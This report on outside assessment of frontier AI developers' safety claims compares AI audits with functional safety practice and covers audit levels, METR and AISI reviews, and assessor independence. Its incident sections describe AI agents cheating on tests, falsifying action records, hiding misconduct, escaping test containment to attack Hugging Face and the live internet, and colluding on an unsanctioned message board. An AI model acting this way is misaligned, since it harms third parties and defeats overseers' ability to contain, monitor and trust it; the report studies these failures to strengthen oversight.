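The assessor is also a security risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a faulty setting during a security compliance review and later used it to access data stored by the bank Capital One. Homewood and colleagues suggest dividing duties, logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues add that even the word probabilities available at AL2 can reveal something about a model's size and design. These risks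 justify controlling access, but other industries give auditors sensitive material under similar controls.

An assessment should cover the models a company uses internally, which are easy to miss. Employees may use a model before its release, or one that the company never releases, and these versions can have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public product. An assessor who examines only the public product may therefore see only the company's safest model. The assessor needs a list of all models in use, what each can do on the company's systems, and who monitors it. To check that the list is complete, the assessor would also need records of how the company used its computing hardware, since unexplained computing time could come from an undeclared model.

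In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to an outside assessment of their internal use of AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they gave the testers more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier exercises. METR wants periodic assessments of internal use to become normal across the industry.

### Decisions and compliance

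Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. This distinction is close to that between a functional safety audit and a functional safety assessment.

Frameworks are hard to check as written. Anthropic's policy in 2025 said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before some decisions, and a company can hardly fail to comply with that. Homewood and colleagues propose turning each commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no. For the objective that a safety case stays accurate after release, their example has five:

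- two named employees monitor the safety case
- the engineer on call has a procedure for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback
- the company reviews its threat model every quarter
- a meeting about the safety case follows each release

The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls. An alternative is to grade the maturity of each process on a five-point scale, often with a target of three, but companies rarely use such scales to judge compliance.

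A review can be thin or thorough:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also daily communications, system logs and the reviewer's own tests |
| Method | Grade the commitments as written | A light set of controls | A full set of controls |
| Made public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
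| If the company falls short | No delay | Delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist assessment is of very little use to outsiders, because they learn neither the result nor how the reviewer reached it. The comprehensive assessment can still miss problems if employees withhold information because they fear for their jobs or will profit from a release. Private interviews and whistleblower protections help employees speak openly.

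Even a flawless compliance review doesn't show that a safety case is adequate, because all five controls could be in place around a case that overlooks the main route to harm. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so. An adequacy reviewer might well object to that, but a compliance reviewer would have no grounds to, because the policy leaves the request to the Trust.

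### Changes after the assessment

Developers change their products constantly. A new tool, a looser filter or a different system prompt can change how dangerous a product is even if the model stays the same. The model may also change, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the version testers receive may differ considerably from the one on sale 20 working days later. An assessment therefore has to identify the exact configuration tested and the conditions under which its result would no longer be valid. The assessor also needs a way to confirm later that customers are getting the same configuration, such as comparing statistical patterns in the answers.

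AI developers also work towards some of the abilities that would invalidate their own safety cases. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness makes a model more useful, so Google DeepMind could expect later models to have more of it. They want each safety case to state which observations would invalidate it.

Reports also change. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, and committed to publishing a further review if the public text changed in ways that affected METR's opinion. Any assessor who sees a draft could take the same precaution with little effort.

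### AI Assurance Levels

The fullest plan for combining these checks is a January 2026 proposal for "frontier AI auditing". It is connected with AVERI, which Brundage describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as an unusually action-oriented think tank that promotes such audits and plans to pilot some itself. The proposal defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit covers the whole company because a sound verdict on one product can badly mislead readers about the rest.

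An AI Assurance Level (AAL) states how much confidence the audit can give:

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; some internal documents and interviews | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; unredacted safety cases, decision records, staff across several functions | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
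| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat | Several million a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that they found no sign, in three weeks of testing, that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could confirm that the company had done no undisclosed training above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant for situations like a treaty between rival governments, where each side expects the other to cheat.

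The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for every developer whose systems are no more than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these developers. According to the proposal, AAL-1 is achievable now, AAL-3 is very difficult at best, and AAL-4 is not yet feasible. The cost figures are loose estimates.

Unlike a SIL, an AAL grades confidence in the auditor's conclusion, and an audit at a high AAL can conclude that the company is dangerous. Clause 8 gives the assessor full access at every SIL and varies only the required independence, while the AAL scheme also varies the access. Below AAL-3, the auditor gets much less access than an assessor of even a SIL 1 pressure trip should have. The proposal acknowledges that some professions would not call AAL-1 an audit. AAL-1 consists of a few weeks of testing and a set of statements taken mostly on trust,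 so a company that advertises an "AAL-1 audit" may lead customers to believe it received much more scrutiny than it did.

### A worked assessment

Suppose a developer declares that its new model does not reach its own threshold for cyberattacks, which is the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network given only a general goal. The developer set up 30 test networks, let the model attack each one ten times, and recorded no successes in 300 attempts.

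The formula for failure-free valve tests gives an upper limit for the true success rate p, with attack successes in place of valve failures:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, and therefore p ≈ 0.0099

So the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below about 1%. But an attacker with a 1% success rate who also made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The threshold does not include a required success rate, so the assessor cannot tell whether 1% would reach it.

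The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If success depends mostly on the network, ten attempts on the same network provide little more evidence than one, and the evidence is closer to 30 trials than 300. The upper limit then rises to about 9.5%. Both limits apply only to the networks, tools, time limit and model version tested, so they don't cover the same model with better tools, which has not been tested.

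An assessor with full clause 8 access would ask questions like these:

| Question | Where to find the answer | With interface access only |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the threshold did the testers apply? | Test plan, earlier frameworks | Only the published wording |
| Which routes to the harm did the company leave out? | Hazard analysis and the people who wrote it | The assessor can guess |
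| Did the testers switch off refusals and filters? | Test records, a version without them | Only if the developer supplies that version |
| How much did tools, time and further training help? | Complete results, the assessor's own training runs | Tools and time only |
| Did the testers drop or repeat any attempts? | Full logs | Unanswerable |
| Did they set the pass mark before they saw the results? | Dated documents, messages | Unanswerable |
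| Did any employee disagree with the conclusion? | Private interviews | Unanswerable |
| Does the company use a stronger model internally? | List of models, computing records | Unanswerable |
| What would make the company withdraw the declaration? | Monitoring plan, decision rules | Only what the company has published |

An assessor with only interface access can more easily refute a company's claim that its model cannot break into networks than confirm it. Getting the model to break into one suitable network would be strong evidence against the claim, whatever the company's files contain. If the assessor fails, as the company's own testers did, the model may lack the ability or the attempt may have been weak, and it is hard to tell which through the interface alone.

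Some real reviews have fallen between these extremes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It lists the material METR had: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In a similar review the year before, METR (2025) also interviewed key employees. An assessor can find errors in the developer's argument with this sort of material, but the developer still chooses the argument and much of the evidence, which differs significantly from clause 8.

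### Claims with no accepted test

An assessor can already verify claims about records, or about measurements that somebody else can repeat. These include claims that the developer ran the tests it reported and got those scores, that the model on sale is the one it tested, that the filter stopped a given share of a given set of attacks, and that the right people saw the right report before they approved the release. Checking these claims takes time and access but doesn't require new science.

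No accepted test shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability under all conditions. Barrett and colleagues stress that tests record behaviour on particular tasks, whereas the safety claim is about what the model could do elsewhere. They argue that behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot support such a high-stakes decision on their own. They also want evidence about how the company works, as in aviation and nuclear power, where a product test is never sufficient. White-box methods may eventually narrow the gap between what tests show and what a model could do, but they are still experimental.

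An assessor also cannot prove that safeguards will hold against future attackers. The assessor can test them with strong attacks and report the results, but those results will become less reliable as attack methods improve. No outsider can yet prove that a company has no undeclared models either, because this would need hardware checks that are part of AAL-4, which is not yet achievable.

An assessor cannot verify that the remaining risk is "low", or that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it, unless someone has set a limit for that risk. Google DeepMind listed several weaknesses in its own safety case and maintained that the case would hold for the near future. Barrett and colleagues found no estimate of how much risk those weaknesses left and no explanation of why that amount was acceptable. More access would not have helped them, because nobody had set a limit.

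## What outside checks of AI developers have found so far

Outsiders have confirmed some narrow claims by AI developers and found faults in others. They have rarely been able to settle whether a model is safe enough, partly because developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study of 75 public system cards, identifies which organisations ran the evaluations the cards cite. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166, or roughly two per card. There are few visible outside evaluators, the same ones recur across developers, and some receive money from the companies they help evaluate.

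Some models get much more outside attention than average. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine outside testers for one developer, including specialists in biology, hacking and deception as well as British and American government bodies. The testers could publish independently after the developer had reviewed and possibly redacted their text, and the developer wrote its own summary of their main findings.

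Readers often can't easily tell how deep such testing went, because most evaluation reports omit the auditors' background, conflicts of interest and access, according to *Audit Cards* (2025). When a system card reports that an outside tester found nothing alarming, the tester may have spent two days with the public product or a month with an unfiltered version. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) finds that outsiders have mostly tested models through a programming interface (API), without seeing the systems inside the company.

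Evaluators also depend on developers for early access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, declares that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Two weeks earlier, METR (2026) had published its own evaluation of Sol, the strongest of the three. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its coding tools and updated its answers to METR's questionnaire about OpenAI's practices.

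METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Sol exploited faults in the test environment or broke the rules of a task more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic tools. In one task, it obtained hidden material that revealed the expected answer.

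| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The upper bound of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

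More attempts of the same kind would not solve this problem, because when a model cheats, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have done the task honestly. Someone timing the valve on the pressure vessel would have the same problem if the valve could alter the stopwatch. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Seven months earlier, it gave a much tighter estimate for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR called that model a low-risk incremental improvement.

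METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI itself had supplied. OpenAI, however, declared that Sol was below High, the threshold beneath Critical. METR's conclusion would still be true if Sol had reached High, so it does not settle whether OpenAI's claim is correct.

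Sol's behaviour had included cheating and attempts to hide misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the incidents and that OpenAI had shared them. That is reasonable, but a monitor that catches clumsy misconduct may miss careful misconduct. METR says it could become more worried if later models show less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Ordinary tests before release cannot establish whether a model behaves better or has learned to hide its misconduct, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

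METR warned that the public should not treat its evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. One set of tests has 95 narrow tasks in four grades of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates on expert-level tasks: 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the top two hardly supports a ranking, because it would be fewer than three tasks even if all 95 were expert-level. Both scored much higher than the two older models.

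AISI also built a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to penetrate. A skilled person would need about 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, making it the second model to do so, after Mythos Preview. This shows that the model is capable of the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, since a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56% would fit the result.

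AISI examined what GPT-6 Astra did without being asked. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software that the target relies on.

This result is consistent with OpenAI's earlier declaration that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity. It cannot confirm OpenAI's other claim, that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, because AISI tests models with some of their safety filters disabled. The result is more relevant to use inside a company, where staff may run models without filters.

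Evaluators are cautious about generalizing from such results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel of Stanford University explains in the same report that a system of several agents (models that act on their own through software tools) has many more sources of variation than a single model.

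### The claim that test environments were contained

A developer that tests a model's hacking skills also claims, usually without writing it down, that the test cannot harm anyone outside it. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself disclosed incidents that contradicted this claim.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that models in its internal cybersecurity tests got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

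Anthropic has disclosed failures too. Charnock and colleagues cite both companies' disclosures as evidence that weak internal monitoring and containment let agents evade oversight, escape from closed environments and reach external infrastructure.

AISI's case is somewhat different, because it had deliberately given its agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. Some targeted real people and organisations, but those actions failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. The most serious instance involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

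An outside tester can evidently make the same kind of mistake as the companies it tests. In this case, AISI had not isolated the agents from the internet and had relied too much on them staying within their task. It has since tightened how it grants internet access and added monitoring that can stop an agent as it acts. IT Brief UK reports that AISI is also reviewing its tests so that containment no longer depends on a model not probing its limits.

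An assessor could check containment in advance more easily than most AI safety claims. The assessor would need a plan of the test network, permission to try to escape it, and a way to confirm that an alarm goes off. Clause 8 of IEC 61508 already includes tools such as compilers in an assessment, and a test environment is a tool in the same sense. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, agents escaped from developers' systems before anyone independent had meaningfully examined them.

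### The Hugging Face investigation

About two weeks after the attack ended, OpenAI gave two METR employees and a Redwood researcher access to its offices, where they spent six days between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains their findings on seven agreed questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

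The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They also received a copy of the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. They could not run the internal research model behind roughly 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its infrastructure themselves.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a broader set of 1,196, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check for remaining gaps, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their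 set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. METR revised its report considerably between visits, so a report based on only the planned two days would have been noticeably poorer.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal its answers. By its creators' estimate, about 30–40% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified small parts of the record of their actions.

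That last finding complicates the work of any assessor who relies on records. METR found only obvious, small-scale falsification and thinks large-scale tampering is unlikely, but cannot rule it out.

Another weakness of the analysis was that AI agents did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and three people could not read them all in six days. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. One of them missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed no deliberate lies but isn't confident that it would have caught them. The messages themselves support the broad findings on collaboration, but individual anecdotes about what agents were thinking deserve more caution.

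The agreement also excluded much of what a safety assessor would want to know. The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the compromise had spread, whether the planned repairs would be enough or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI published its own report the same day, but METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's requirements for a thorough investigation include running every model involved to reproduce the behaviour, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. At OpenAI, METR got interviews and most of the transcripts, but it could not run the main model and did not study the training data.

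### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's own argument that its models are safe enough several times, rather than testing a model from scratch. METR (2025) examined a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by these models was very low but not negligible. METR saw the unredacted drafts and agreed with the conclusion.

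In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found that Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 mostly presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, an automated news summary, lists two concerns behind that judgement: Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognises a test, which would weaken the evidence on its intentions, and some misbehaviour might have gone undetected. In either case, serious problems could exist even though none were observed.

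METR objected that Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risk from automated research had a more basic fault, because it overlooked what might happen before full automation, when AI could already be speeding up AI research substantially. It also questioned Anthropic's use of survey answers, because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated responses to such surveys.

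The missing stage is like the missing chemical reaction in the pressure vessel example. Anthropic could have measured perfectly how far its models were from the original threshold of replacing a researcher and still not have found the omitted route to harm.

METR then wrote an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It still recommends that readers use the original review, which covers the report as METR first received it. This is useful because a reader who saw only the corrected argument and a favourable review of it would not learn that anything had been wrong.

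METR has also tested a safeguard from inside Anthropic. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the test exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Testing the model through its API could not have revealed them, because the monitoring system is separate from the model.

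### Whether companies act on the findings

A check improves safety only if someone acts on what it finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Casper and three colleagues, looks for public evidence that companies do. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings, then narrowed them down:

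| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Those that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with no specific, proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86.0%) |

A measure counted as a response only if the company publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. It also had to be specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Only 25 of the 179 significant findings received such a response. The researchers also looked for effects on public policy and found them for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of the 40 involved binding action.

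The 86% is the share of findings with no documented response, which may be higher than the share of dangers that companies ignored. It includes any case where a company fixed a fault without saying so, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the share without any real response would fall to 43%. Companies sometimes have a decent reason to keep quiet, since announcing a repaired weakness can help attackers look for similar ones.

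Outsiders cannot credit AI companies for repairs they cannot see. In functional safety, an assessor who gives a qualified acceptance returns to check whether the team has done the remedial work. The Belfer researchers therefore recommend formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport. Their study shows that the public usually cannot find out whether AI companies have acted on outside findings, but it does not establish that companies neglect most of them.

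### Tests of models and assessments of claims

Set beside the checks in IEC 61508, most of this work corresponds to testing one component. Few outsiders have judged a complete safety claim:

| Check | What the outsiders examined | Claim at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, through an API | Below High for self-improvement | Open; METR judged it below Critical |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra | The model in simulations | Safeguards are sufficient | Open |
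| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Part of one safeguard | Monitoring catches harmful agents | Corrected; new vulnerabilities found |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Records of one incident | Test agents were isolated | Already disproved by the attack; investigators described how the agents behaved |
| METR on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Anthropic's argument and unredacted evidence | Sabotage risk is very low | Confirmed |
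| METR on automated research | Anthropic's argument and some non-public evidence | Catastrophic risk is very low | Gap found in the argument |

The reviews of Anthropic's reports come closest to a functional safety assessment, because METR judged whether the evidence supported a conclusion about risk. But each review covered only one kind of risk. A complete assessment of a release would also have to cover weapons, cyberattacks, the security of the model weights and the filters on the version customers use.

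METR took a wider approach in its pilot assessment of internal AI use at four developers. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it examined the risk that agents inside these companies might operate outside human control. Comparing developers on one hazard helps identify problems common to the industry, but the assessment did not cover other hazards. METR lists a second exercise for August to October 2026.

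Evaluators and companies do not generally claim more than this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes third-party assessments as a complement to internal work that can help confirm a developer's testing methods. AISI has stated that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". The critical essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* quotes this statement in arguing against the whole practice, and objects that such tests leave the public to prove a system dangerous when the developer should have to prove it safe. IEC 61508 does require the developer to prove safety, and an assessor who finds too little evidence can recommend rejection without finding a fault in the equipment.

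## What makes an assessor independent

Clause 8 of IEC 61508 grades assessors by their distance from the development work, from an independent person up to an independent organisation. But a maker can influence an assessor in other ways. A firm with its own offices and management may still depend on the maker for its income, its next assignment, the documents it reads and permission to publish. Independence therefore has at least five dimensions:

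| Dimension | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Organisational separation | Does the assessor report to anyone responsible for the work? |
| Money | Who pays, and can they stop paying if they dislike the result? |
| Choice of assessor | Who picks the assessor, and who can pick a different one next time? |
| Access | Can the assessor get evidence that the maker did not offer? |
| Control over publication | Who decides what outsiders learn? |

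An assessor can do well on some of these and badly on others. Aviation, pollution control and medical devices each have a well-documented case.

### Boeing's own representatives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, has too few engineers to check every part of a new design, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Employees known as authorised representatives examine their own company's designs on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing, these representatives stayed on the company's payroll and worked under its managers.

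Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, in which it could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped a condition based on acceleration, so a bad reading from one angle sensor was now enough to trigger the system. FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know how powerful it had become. Under IEC 61508, the team would have had to return to the hazard analysis after a change like this and repeat every later phase.

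The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the 737 MAX crashes and reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several authorised representatives knew of the test, but none told the FAA.

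These representatives had better access than any outsider could expect, but they were not separate from Boeing. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, which gave it a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor feature. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

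The committee's majority staff wrote the report after two disasters, and it says little about how often delegation works well. But it shows that knowledge inside a company is not enough if the people who have it can't safely pass it on.

### Who hires the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

Most evidence about independence comes from scandals, and it is hard to tell whether a different arrangement would have prevented them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is a rare exception. Many industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee.

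Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took both powers away from some of the plants. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the usual system and put 233, selected at random, under a new one with these features:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
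- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other technical staff went back to some plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these back-checks.

The back-checks also showed that auditors in the usual system missed about seven in every eight plants that exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% were. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the legal limit.

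Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a polluting plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

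Back-checks can deter false reports even if they cover only a minority of readings. If inspectors repeat one reading in five, chosen at random, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients for work will distort their reports in their clients' favor, and that changing the incentives can correct much of this. It doesn't show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would achieve alone, because the treated plants got all three.

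The Gujarat result may not transfer directly to safety assessment. A second inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney to find out whether the first reported them falsely. Someone could similarly rerun an AI developer's test and compare the scores, but nobody can check a judgement that the remaining risk is "low" in this way. Random assignment also needs a pool of roughly interchangeable auditors, which AI does not have yet. Finally, an honest report had consequences in Gujarat because a regulator could punish the plants, whereas a similar report about an AI developer might change very little.

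### A certifier that never looked: PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. European law required an outside certifier, and PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation that had no part in designing or making the implants.

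TÜV Rheinland had to review the design documents and check PIP's quality system. Its auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008. PIP knew when they were coming, and its staff hid the industrial gel beforehand. The auditors did not test the implants or inspect the company's business records. French regulators found evidence of the gel during an inspection in March 2010.

Purchase records would probably have exposed the fraud, since a company that buys too little medical gel to fill its implants must be using something else. But in 2017 the European Court of Justice held that medical device certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. French courts later still found the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, negligent, and European rules now require unannounced audits.

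PIP chose and paid its certifier, as the plants in Gujarat did, so money may also have contributed to the failure. But a publicly funded certifier would also have missed the gel if it had only read the same documents on the same announced dates. An assessor who sees only the test records that an AI developer selects could miss problems for much the same reason.

### Who pays AI evaluators

METR has done much of the outside work on loss-of-control risks and, unusually, accepts no payment for it, although companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to models and free tokens. According to CNBC (2026), it also took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. METR is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, more than five times its total contributions for 2024.

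Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is doing a six-week assessment inside OpenAI without a fee, though OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing devices and workspace. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly to embed staff from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, who will test safeguards and examine whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work and thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A pool would resemble the one in Gujarat, as long as the companies paying into it could not choose which assessor received their money.

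Refusing fees removes an evaluator's most obvious conflict of interest, but the evaluator still needs the company's permission to come back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to "let us back in". If OpenAI excluded METR, METR would lose no revenue, but it would lose the access that most of its evaluations depend on. That access may matter more than a fee to a small organisation that wants to study the most advanced models.

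Donations can also raise doubts about an assessor's independence. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, lists the early funders of AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. They include current and former employees of AI developers and an AI insurance company, which could benefit if audits became common. Kahn also notes that the companies under audit often lure away people with auditing skills. An evaluator may therefore be assessing a future employer, regardless of who pays for the assessment.

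The independence of Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is harder to judge. OpenAI chose it as one of four outside groups for embedded assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the prospect of a sale at that price could still influence how a company treats a potential buyer.

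### Who chooses them

In all these arrangements the AI developer picks its assessor. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, in which bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. An agency that gave low ratings risked losing business to a more generous one.

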